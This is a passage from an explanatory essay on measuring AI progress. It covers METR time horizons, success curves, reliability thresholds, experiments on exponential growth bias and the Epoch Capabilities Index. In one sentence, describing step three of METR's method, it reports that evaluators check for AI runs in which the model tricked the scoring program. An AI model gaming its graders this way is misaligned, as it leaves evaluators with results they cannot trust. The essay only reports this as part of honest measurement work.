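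The last column of the table shows that a lower β makes the leap more gradual. We can calculate β by comparing a model's 50% time horizon with its 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five. Under the formula, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times as long as the 80% horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that factor is roughly five, which gives a β of 0.86. Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower β, about 0.6, because its 50% horizon was twelve hours and its 80% horizon was only a little over one.

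Part of that may come from the shape of the formula. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) observes that the curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, while real models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. A few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR refitted the data for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours, which puts β above 0.9. METR also found that using a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than using a separate slope for each. So β = 1 is on the steep side but not unreasonable for a worked example.

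The bottom of the curve is probably flatter than the table shows. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so a model whose time horizon rises through that range would improve its chances on an eight-hour task by less than the formula implies.

### When 2% to 4% is a big step

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who takes part in a forecasting panel, found that several of his own forecasts had been far too low. One reason he gives in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) is that he had not fully appreciated how steady progress on a log curve works. Todd writes that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as a rise from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%.

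The success curve shows when this is right. With β at 1, one doubling of the time horizon takes a score of p to

2p / (1 + p)

When p is small, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, so the score nearly doubles. A score of 2% goes to 3.9%. A score of 10% goes to 18%, so a forecast of 20% would be slightly too high and a forecast of 12% much too low. A score of 50% goes to 67%, and 80% goes to 89%. The table gives the number of doublings behind various changes in score.

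| Change in score | Percentage points | Doublings of the time horizon (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.3 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 1.2 |
| 40% to 80% | 40 | 2.6 |
| 49% to 51% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 1.0 |

Todd's rule therefore works only at low scores. At 40%, it predicts 80% after one doubling, while the formula gives 57%, and at 60% it predicts an impossible 120%. Near the top, progress is easier to see in the failure rate. Going from 96% to 98% halves the failures and takes as much improvement as going from 2% to 4%, though the gain would look negligible in a news report.

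Plotting the logarithm of the odds of success puts all these changes on an equal footing, because it rises in a straight line when the time horizon grows exponentially. This is only as accurate as the success curve, and many benchmarks consist of exam questions with no measured human completion time. For those, the doublings in the table are an analogy. But as long as the score follows some kind of S-curve, a percentage point in the middle of the range takes less underlying progress to gain than one at either end.

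How abruptly a benchmark's score rises depends on its mix of tasks. On the benchmark of eight-hour tasks, each doubling of the time horizon adds between 0.2 and about 17 points. The rise would be steadier on a benchmark with tasks from one minute to 17 hours long, spaced evenly on a log scale. With β at 1, its score would climb from 10% to 90% over the ten doublings from a one-minute horizon to a 17-hour one. Each doubling would add between six and nine points, so progress would look almost linear. But most benchmarks, as METR notes, cover a relatively narrow range of difficulty, so their scores tend to stay near zero, rise quickly and then level off near the maximum.

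### How reliable is reliable enough

Users of AI set thresholds of their own when they decide how often a tool may fail. Someone who can check the output quickly might be happy with a model that succeeds half the time. Someone who can't check it may want 99%. Rearranging the success curve gives the time horizon that a model needs in order to complete a task of length t with probability p:

h = t · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

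For an eight-hour task with β at 1, a model needs a time horizon of eight hours to succeed 50% of the time, 32 hours to succeed 80% of the time, and 792 hours to succeed 99% of the time. A user who needs 99% reliability must therefore wait 6.6 doublings longer than one who accepts 50%, which is 46 months at a seven-month doubling time and 24 months at a 3.6-month doubling time. With β at 0.86, the extra wait is 7.7 doublings, or 54 and 28 months. Throughout that wait, the two users can truthfully give opposite reports of whether AI does the job.

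The actual wait for very high reliability could be even longer, because the curve does not account for occasional failures on easy tasks. METR does not publish 99% time horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at very similar rates.

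## What experiments show about judging exponential growth

The popular argument about AI depends on the psychological claim that people extend exponential growth as a straight line and therefore guess too low. Researchers have tested that claim since the 1970s, mostly with invented figures for pollution, savings or disease. Nearly every experiment finds that people underestimate where such growth will end up, a tendency researchers call exponential growth bias. But the size of the bias depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question, and people's estimates often don't lie on a straight line.

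### The 1975 experiment

Most later work builds on *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), by the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria. They showed people the first few values of a rising series, such as an index of pollution, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives an example in which an index is 3 in 1971 and rises to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over the next four years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, a growth rate of 172% a year. At that rate, the index reaches 22,026 in 1980.

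Wagenaar and Sagaria described people's answers with a formula that has two adjustable numbers, α and β (unrelated to the α and β in earlier formulas):

b(t) = α · x₀ · (1 + r)^(βt)

Here b(t) is the level a person expects after t periods, x₀ is the starting level and r is the true growth rate. Someone with α and β both equal to 1 is exactly right. A β below 1 shrinks the exponent, so that with β at 0.2 a person expects five years to bring the growth that really takes one. That is the same as believing the doubling time to be five times as long as it is. α scales the whole answer up or down, however fast the growth. (Wagenaar's own version applies α again in every period, which makes no difference when α is 1.)

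For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. The table shows the example series continued using those values, with α at 1, alongside other ways of continuing it.

| Way of continuing 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | Level in 1980 |
|---|---|
| Formula with β = 0.04 (typical for graphs) | 181 |
| Formula with β = 0.20 (typical for numbers) | 403 |
| Linear: repeat the last gain of 93 every year | 613 |
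| Quadratic: let the yearly gain keep rising by 58 | 1,483 |
| Exponential | 22,026 |

By this estimate, a typical participant would have done better by drawing a straight line through the last two points. Participants differed mainly in α. Timmers and Wagenaar think that the task was too hard for everyone, and that those who came closer did so by choosing larger numbers in general, more or less regardless of the growth rate. In a follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported that a longer series doesn't help.

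The experiment became much better known during the COVID-19 pandemic, when scientists cited it to explain why the public had been slow to react. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) objects to this and treats the study as flawed research that may become self-fulfilling. The title suggests that Hamann disputes the method more than the conclusion.

Five numbers can't establish that a series will keep growing exponentially, so a low answer in the 1975 study may reflect doubt about the trend rather than a mistake about compounding. Growth of 172% a year is also far outside most people's experience, and such a series is hard to continue without a calculator. Later experimenters addressed these problems by stating the growth rate, using slower growth, paying for accuracy and letting people use whatever tools they liked, but people still guessed too low. The finding that people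 underestimate exponential growth therefore no longer depends on the 1975 study, although a β of 0.2 shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of human judgment.

### Between simple and compound interest

The economists Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, proposed a model with only one adjustable number. It places each person somewhere between simple interest, which people earn only on the original sum, and compound interest, which they also earn on earlier interest. Call the person's accuracy a (Levy and Tasoff write it as α). At a constant growth rate, the expected level after t periods is

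b(t) = x₀ · [(1 + ar)ᵗ + (1 − a)rt]

When a is 1, the second term vanishes and the person's estimate is correct. When a is 0, the formula becomes x₀(1 + rt), which is linear growth. For values in between, the person estimates as if part of the interest went back into the account and earned more, while the rest was set aside and earned nothing.

In one question, $100 grows by 10% per period for 20 periods. The correct answer is $673. Someone who ignores compounding would answer $300, and someone with an accuracy of 0.53 would answer $375.

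That 0.53 was the median in a survey of 569 members of a US household panel. Levy and Tasoff estimated each participant's accuracy from ten questions, allowed a week to answer, and paid 80 cents for each answer within 10% of the truth. About a third of the participants had an accuracy of zero, and only 4% were fully correct. Accuracy did not correlate with education or age. Participants were free to use a calculator or ask a friend, but only 6% reported using an online calculator. Those who did had a median accuracy of 0.96.

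Some participants thus did treat exponential growth as a straight line, as the popular argument describes, but they were a minority. Most allowed for some compounding, but not enough. The straight-line tendency was also only moderately stable. Among people who received no extra help, 62% of those with an accuracy of zero on Levy and Tasoff's first set of questions scored zero again on the second.

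One question, what $100 becomes after a single period at 4%, tested this model against the 1975 formula. The older formula, with β at 0.2 and α at 1, predicts an answer of about $100.80. The newer one predicts that everybody will answer $104, because nothing has compounded yet. Three quarters of the participants said $104. Their errors start in the second period, when the interest from the first period also earns interest.

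The choice of period therefore matters. A debt that grows by 1% a day becomes nearly 38 times as large in a year, but a borrower who doesn't understand compounding would expect it to become only 4.65 times as large. If the lender instead quotes the growth over a full year, the same borrower will estimate the debt after one year correctly. Levy and Tasoff point out that this gives lenders a reason to quote rates over short periods, and that Britain's largest payday lender advertised its loans at 1% a day.

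The survey also shows when the bias does little harm. Over 20 periods of 5% growth, even someone who ignores compounding gives an estimate only 25% too low, and someone with an accuracy of 0.9 gives one 5% too low.

### Hard sums and wrong ideas

Someone without a calculator may give a low answer only because 1.1 to the power of 20 is hard to work out in their head. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, separated this arithmetic problem from conceptual ones, such as not knowing which calculation to do. They gave 76 German business students 14 questions about household finance, first with only pen and paper and then again with a pocket calculator. The error that disappeared with the calculator was arithmetic, and the rest was conceptual.

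The share of answers within 10% of the truth was 7.9% without the calculator and 74.5% with it. With the calculator, the share reached 89% on the simplest questions, such as the future value of an investment, but only 9.9% on the hardest, which asked about savings plans with yearly contributions. These students had studied compound interest the year before, so the results are better evidence about trained people than about the public. For these students, at least, most of the error on simple growth questions came from doing the calculation in their heads.

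In the first round, the median answer was 54% too low when students projected an amount forward, and 41% too high when they worked back from a future amount to a present one. Both answers imply too little growth in between. Difficulty with arithmetic doesn't explain this pattern, because random mistakes should be too high about as often as too low. People who can't do the calculation seem to guess, and their guesses allow for too little compounding.

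People also trust these guesses too much. On average, the German students estimated a 37% chance that an unaided answer was within 10% of the truth, nearly five times the actual share. On the savings-plan questions, they estimated a 59% chance when using the calculator, but the true figure was about 10%. They were willing to pay €8.65 for the calculator on those questions, although it raised their earnings by €1.62.

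Levy and Tasoff had found something similar in a laboratory experiment with 96 students in California. A perfect answer earned $25, and students working without help earned $11.33 on average, so the correct answer was worth at least $13.67 to them, but they offered $5.70 for it. By this measure, 86% of the students were overconfident, and the least accurate tended to be the most overconfident. The students would also have paid $4.59 for a spreadsheet, which did not improve their results.

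The type of question could explain why the calculator helped and the spreadsheet didn't. The Californian questions included savings plans, fees and fluctuating interest rates, and a spreadsheet is little use to someone who doesn't know how to set up the problem. In both experiments, people misjudged where they needed help. This may be why the bias persists among adults who carry a calculator in their pocket, since people who are confident in a guess have no reason to check it.

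### How the wording changes the answer

The pandemic gave researchers an example of fast growth that people cared about. In late March, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested 459 students at Swiss universities who were not studying science or engineering. Each question described a country with 974 cases of a disease. In one version, cases grew by 26% a day, and in another they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. The experiment repeated these questions with slower growth of 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days. The students answered by intuition, without calculators.

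| Students were told | and had to estimate | Fast growth: share who underestimated it | Median answer (correct) | Slow growth: share who underestimated it | Median answer (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | Cases after 30 days | 90% | 15,000 (about 1 million) | 65% | 5,000 (13,000) |
| Doubling time | Cases after 30 days | 67% | 256,000 (about 1 million) | 41% | 15,000 (13,000) |
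| Growth rate | Days until 1 million | 42% | 30 (30) | 54% | 90 (80) |
| Doubling time | Days until 1 million | 21% | 30 (30) | 28% | 80 (80) |

If cases grew linearly, rising each day by 26% of the original 974, there would be about 8,600 after 30 days. The median answer of 15,000 is higher than that but still nearly 70 times too low. Knowing the doubling time helps a great deal because students can then count doublings. Thirty days contain ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. The median answer with the doubling time, 256,000, equals 974 rounded up to 1,000 and doubled eight times, so some students may have understood the method but miscounted the doublings.

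We can also use these medians to test the two models. The correct answer is 77 times as large for fast growth as for slow growth, but the median answer from students given the growth rate was only three times as large. Fitting the 1975 formula to those two medians gives an α of 2.7 and a β of 0.25, close to the β of 0.20 that Wagenaar and Sagaria found 45 years earlier. For students given the doubling time, β is 0.65. A formula with two adjustable numbers can always fit two medians, so the fit proves little. But Levy and Tasoff's model has only one adjustable number, accuracy, which must be about 0.5 for slow growth and 0.3 for fast growth to match the answers of students given the growth rate. Their model handles the first period better, but the 1975 formula better captures how little people's answers change with the growth rate.

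That weak response matters whenever someone compares two rates. Schonger and Sele also asked how many cases the country would avoid by cutting daily growth from 26% to 9%. The correct answer is about 985,000. The median answer was 8,600 among students given growth rates and 82,000 among those given doubling times. When the question was how many days the country would gain, the medians were 60 and 50, respectively, and the correct answer was 50.

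Students answered more accurately when asked for a date than for a quantity, however the growth was described. One reason may be that the range of plausible dates is smaller. An estimate of the number of cases that is too low by a factor of 64 is six doublings, or 18 days, behind. But 30 days is also a round figure that people might guess without calculating, so the exactly correct median for fast growth may be partly luck. The slow-growth median of exactly 80 days among students given the doubling time is more convincing, since few people would pick 80 at random.

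Knowing about the bias did little to prevent it. Of the students who had to estimate cases from the growth rate, 83% thought that most other participants had guessed too low, but 90% of the group had guessed too low themselves.

### Going step by step

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, ran three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7% on average. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did. However, the task tested memory as well as judgement. People who had forgotten the daily figures and guessed a middling number for each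 day would have made much the same errors.

In the second study, some participants first read three sentences warning that many people wrongly assume steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates then curved upwards more, though they still fell short of the real curve. These participants were also more supportive of social distancing.

In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half of them made the estimate directly, while the others first wrote down a figure for every third day along the way. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, a difference of about one and a half of the five doublings in that period.

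Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this with 124 German political science students in November 2020, after months of news coverage about exponential growth. Working in steps raised estimates by 142%. Jäckle and Ettensperger also found signs that 10% to 15% of Lammers and colleagues' participants had answered carelessly, giving wildly high figures from the first step onwards, which would inflate the averages in that earlier study. The German result is probably the safer guide to the size of the effect, but it combines two kinds of help, because only the students who worked in steps were told to double the number every three days, while the others had to work that out from two case counts.

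Working in steps changed people's opinions less consistently than their estimates. The German students who worked in steps were more in favour of limits on social contact than the other students, but the two groups hardly differed in their views on masks and restaurant closures.

Working in steps succeeds for the same reason that people get the first period right in Levy and Tasoff's survey. Each step is a single doubling, which almost anyone can do, and it starts from a figure that already includes the earlier growth. However, people must know the doubling time and stop to use it.

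### Turning the series upside down

As a different remedy, Timmers and Wagenaar showed the same process as a decline. Population growth becomes a fall in square miles per person, and rising prices become a fall in the amount of petrol a dollar buys. They showed 21 falling series to 35 students in Utrecht, allowing 30 seconds for each. One group predicted the value five years ahead.

The median β rose from about 0.20 to between 0.54 and 0.65. The best quarter of the students were roughly right, but the weakest quarter hardly improved. If the earlier example is reversed, the index falls from 22,026 to 403 in four years and should reach about 3 five years later. With the median values from the experiment, the formula predicts an answer of about 10, three or four times too high. For the rising series, the typical answer would be about 55 times too low.

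A second group had to estimate when the series would reach a given level, and did better still. The right answer was always 1980, and even the weaker students gave answers from 1980 to 1982. This fits what Schonger and Sele found more than 40 years later, that people judge dates better than quantities.

Falling series are easier because most of the change has already happened in the numbers shown, and the answer must lie between the last number and zero. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that people always extrapolate in a straight line. In the example, the index drops by 694 in the last year shown, from 1,097 to 403, and an equal drop the next year would take it below zero. People extrapolating in a straight line would therefore overestimate the decline, but these students underestimated it.

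The benefit was smaller with graphs. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 27 students pairs of curves that would reach the edge of the chart at the same moment. One curve in each pair was steep at the start, and the other would become steep later. In 67% of the judgements, students expected the curve that was steep at the start to reach the edge first.

### Reading growth from a chart

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue linear and exponential trends in scatterplots. Participants extended the linear trends precisely and with little bias, but they underestimated the exponential ones. A log scale, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, reduced the underestimation.

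In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers charts of the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Each epidemic appeared on both a linear and a log scale, with a vertical axis that ended at either 1,000 or 10,000. People did worst with a linear scale ending at 10,000, which squeezed the whole curve into the bottom tenth of the chart. On a log scale, the axis limit made no difference. For the slowest epidemic, with average growth of 31% a day, the log-scale estimates were close to correct. For the three fastest, estimates were clearly better on the log scale than on the linear one only when the axis ended at 10,000.

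To imitate COVID-19, Hutzler and colleagues made the daily growth rate fall throughout, from 100% at the start to between 22% and 29% by day 30, so these curves weren't true exponentials. On a log scale such a curve bends downwards, and anyone who extends it as a straight line will guess too high. The estimates for the slowest epidemic may therefore have been accurate partly because two errors cancelled out.

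Log scales can make values harder to read but trends easier to predict. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) gave 95 Lithuanian students a chart of invented case numbers in three countries, drawn on either a linear or a log scale. When asked to read off a value, 86% answered correctly with the linear scale and 42% with the log scale. Many of those who misread the log scale took the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 to mean about 500, when it means about 300. But when asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% answered correctly with the log scale and 60% with the linear one.

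When the students forecast a number, they guessed too low on the linear scale and too high on the log scale. A short lesson reduced their difficulties with both scales. Computer science students learned more from it than language students, though they had done no better beforehand. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also cite evidence that professional ecologists read graphs more accurately when the axes are linear.

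On linear charts, people may see that growth is curved but mistake the kind of curve. Ciccione and colleagues suggest that their participants may have taken noisy exponentials for quadratics. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, had already argued that people's estimates follow polynomials, which include linear and quadratic growth, rather than an exponential with too small an exponent. Children may confuse these curves too. *Intuitions of mathematical curves in young children’s drawings* reports that first graders continued curved lines as curves 66% of the time and straight lines as straight 97% of the time, but did not distinguish quadratics from exponentials.

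It is easy to mistake exponential growth for quadratic growth because the two can stay close for several periods, as in the earlier table of growth types, before the exponential pulls far ahead. Someone who thinks AI progress is quadratic would agree that it is speeding up but still expect far too little progress later.

### When nobody knows the growth rate

Nearly all the people in these experiments were students or members of the general public, and they spent seconds or minutes on each answer. Expertise alone may not reduce the bias, since Melnik-Leroy and colleagues summarise earlier research as finding that it has little or no effect. But professional forecasters can spend weeks on a question, use a computer and revise their answer when new figures arrive, so they should mostly avoid the arithmetic errors that Cordes and colleagues measured.

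A more serious difference is that experimenters usually fix the growth rate, so they know the correct answer. Jäckle and Ettensperger's task used figures from the real American outbreak, with 25,000 confirmed cases on 22 March 2020 and 50,000 three days later. Doubling every three days gives 1.6 million on 9 April. But growth slowed, so the confirmed total that day was under half a million. A student who guessed 400,000 would have shown severe exponential growth bias, even though the guess was close to the real total.

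An expert who extends the straight line on METR's log chart avoids the errors participants made in these experiments, but still has to judge whether the doubling time will stay the same. The experiments don't measure how well people make that judgment, so they can't show on their own whether exponential growth bias explains mistaken forecasts about AI.

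## Which measures of AI progress grow by a constant percentage

Whether AI improves at a constant percentage rate depends on the measure. People who say it does may mean the money and computing power that go into AI, its benchmark scores, its time horizons, or an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. These measures can grow at different rates even when they describe the same progress, and for some of them a percentage growth rate means very little.

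| Kind of measure | Example | Natural zero? | Can it grow by a constant percentage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Dollars spent on computing power | Yes | Yes, while the money lasts |
| Bounded score | Share of questions answered correctly | Yes | Not for long |
| Time horizon | Length of task completed half the time | Yes | Yes |
| Constructed index | Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | No | Only after someone chooses how to convert it |

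Bounded scores are easy to rule out, because constant percentage growth would sooner or later take them past 100%.

### Spending more to gain the same amount

Inputs have grown very fast in some places. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers the company's own use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. The median OpenAI researcher used them modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the company's list prices, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Agents worked fewer total hours than the human staff until June, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every human workday. In November, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported bills of up to $23,000 a day.

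These figures don't measure how fast the agents' output is growing. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than its usage figures, because computing power is limited and researchers will spend more and more of their time on the work that agents do worst.

There is also a mathematical reason why inputs and results can grow so differently. A common rule of thumb in machine learning is that performance rises with the logarithm of the resources a developer uses. If R is the amount of resources and C is capability on some index, then

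C = a + b · log₂ R

where a and b are constants. Doubling R adds b points to C, whether the budget goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The table compares a budget that doubles every year with one that grows by a fixed amount, taking b as 10 and starting the index at 100.

| Year | Budget that doubles | Index | Budget that grows by 1 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
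| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 110 | 2 | 110 |
| 2 | 4 | 120 | 3 | 116 |
| 3 | 8 | 130 | 4 | 120 |
| 4 | 16 | 140 | 5 | 123 |
| 5 | 32 | 150 | 6 | 126 |

A developer who wants ten more points every year has to double the budget every year, so spending grows exponentially while the index grows linearly. If the budget instead grows linearly, the yearly gain shrinks from ten points to under three. Better algorithms and cheaper chips increase the effective computing each dollar buys, so R should measure effective computing, but the score still depends on the logarithm of R.

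The rule therefore weakens the argument that exponential spending produces exponential capability, because capability as measured by the ECI rises in a straight line. Whatever one cares about grows exponentially only if the index is a kind of logarithm of it, and the ECI may be one.

### Fourteen points a year or ten times a year

Epoch AI builds the ECI with item-response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to compare students who took different exams. The method assigns each model an ability score and each test a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. In the simplest version, adding a fixed number of points to a model's ability multiplies its odds of success on a given question by a fixed factor. Nguyen and Fithian note that the ECI, unlike the time horizon, isn't tied to anything outside the tests. This lets Epoch AI merge many benchmarks,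 but it makes a point on the index harder to interpret.

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The percentage increase depends on where the scale begins. Going from 150 to 164 is a rise of 9.3%. If Epoch AI added 1,000 to every score, the ranking of models and the gaps between them would stay the same, but the same 14-point rise would be only 1.2%. Because the ECI has no natural zero, its percentage growth rate is meaningless, just as it is for temperature in Celsius.

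To compare the index with a time horizon, someone has to choose a conversion. Suppose k points on the index go with one doubling of the horizon h. Then, for an index value I,

h = h₀ · 2^(I/k)

and a steady rise in I produces exponential growth in h. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, 14 points a year works out at 4.2 points per doubling. At seven months per doubling, k is 8.2. The same 14 points a year is thus tenfold growth with one conversion and 3.3-fold growth with the other, and nothing in the index favours either.

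METR's data suggest that the two kinds of measure are closer than they look. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to estimate an item-response ability score for each of 26 AI models. When they stretched and shifted those scores to fit METR's chart, the results were almost identical to METR's estimates, and visibly closer to them than the time horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own improved method. They suggest that METR may inadvertently be estimating something other than a time horizon. METR's chart may be best understood as an ability index labeled in hours.

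Whether AI progress is linear or exponential therefore depends, at least in part, on the choice of unit. Lewis's objection that no available scale measures equal amounts of "better" with equal units applies to hours as well as points. But a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task regardless of what anyone thinks about AI, so the growth rate of the time horizon at least describes a real change in task length.

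### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's method has five steps.

1. METR collects tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The January 2026 set has 228 of them, and the longest take a person about 30 hours.
2. It pays professionals to do the tasks against the clock, typically with about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, because it averages ratios.) For 29% of the tasks there is no usable measurement, and METR relies on an expert's estimate.
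3. Each AI model attempts every task six times, with software tools and a limit on how long it can work. Staff check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program and correct the result.
4. METR fits a success curve to each model's results and reads off the 50% time horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the same account of this step.
5. METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line.

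The slope of that line gives the doubling time, and two models are enough for a rough estimate. The first GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. That is 61 times as long, or 5.9 doublings in 29 months, which gives a doubling time of 4.9 months. METR fits the line to every model that was the best available when it came out, so its own estimate for the period is slightly different.

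The release date appears only in the last step. Nguyen and Fithian stress this because it means nothing in the earlier steps forces the horizons to rise exponentially. They challenge several of METR's statistical choices but accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding.

METR also counts something as one task only if it is a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them at once. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault.

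### The doubling time keeps changing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted signs of acceleration in 2024. In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on the larger set of tasks and compared the trends.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth factor per year, new tasks |
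|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 |

(The factor of 3.3 used earlier comes from rounding 196 days up to seven months. For the longest trend, METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.)

A quantity growing at a constant percentage rate has the same doubling time whenever you start measuring. The time horizon's doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, on both sets of tasks, so its growth over the whole period since 2019 has been faster than exponential. The growth rate may have risen gradually, or the time horizon may have followed one exponential until about 2023 and a steeper one afterwards. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth models to the January data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

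In November 2026 the figure was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is longer than January's 89 days, but the difference doesn't show that progress slowed, because the January figure came from a handful of models released over about two years. METR has also since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

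Changing the tasks can alter the doubling time even when the models stay the same. In January, new tasks cut METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so have a slightly different trend.

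These differences look larger when expressed as yearly growth factors. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, put the new rate at tenfold a year. METR's own figures that month support rates from sevenfold to 17-fold, depending on which model the fit starts with.

Anthropic's models have also climbed the company's version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to a METR estimate reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). If points on the index convert to doublings at a fixed rate, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would now double every 3.7 months. METR is cautious about the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives only part of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found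 most informative. METR writes that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

A constant percentage rate is a fair approximation over a year or two, but a poor one over the whole record. Even without exponential growth bias, a forecaster who treated the average rate since 2019 as fixed would have expected too little progress after 2023.

### Errors that move the line and errors that tilt it

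The human times are the weakest part of the method. METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) calculates how much this matters by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

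The logarithm explains why one result is so much sturdier than the other. If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and

log₂(c · h) = log₂ c + log₂ h

Multiplying every horizon by a constant c moves the line up or down by log₂ c on a log₂ scale and leaves its slope unchanged. An error of 2.3 times is 1.2 doublings, so it would change the date at which AI reached a given horizon by about eight months if the doubling time is seven months, or about four months if it is 3.6 months.

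An error that grows with task length changes the slope. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the public data can't rule out. The measured times for hard tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and the true horizons of recent models would be further ahead of those of older models than METR's chart shows. For example, if the correct time were the measured time raised to the power 1.1, log₂ h would grow 10% faster and the doubling time would be 9% shorter.

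In March 2026 METR corrected a smaller error of this kind in its own curve-fitting, which had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of earlier ones. The correction lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. METR warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to how the curve was fitted because the best models could now do nearly all the tasks. By May METR had added a notice to its page of estimates that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks.

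In their October paper, Nguyen and Fithian raise a different question, whether equal ratios mean equal progress. As noted earlier, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They checked this by comparing models' chances of success on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. A model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly better at every length than one with a 4-minute horizon, while other jumps of similar size on METR's chart came with much larger improvements.

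Their result doesn't overturn the straight-line trend, since ability scores calculated without hours rise in nearly the same way. But it weakens the literal reading of the chart, that the tasks models can do have lengthened by the same percentage each year. The evidence is stronger that the models' ability has risen steadily. Nguyen and Fithian add that there is no prior reason to expect tasks longer than today's to follow the pattern of the existing ones. The next tenfold increase in length could be unusually easy or unusually hard.

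Time horizons also depend on the subject. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a well-known collection of maths and programming puzzles. It also uses a rival formula in which the chance of success falls exponentially as a puzzle gets longer. The two methods rank the models in much the same order and give similar horizons. But the paper advises against treating a horizon as a constant of the model, because it depends on the kind of task and on whose times are used as the human standard.

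### When a long task comes apart

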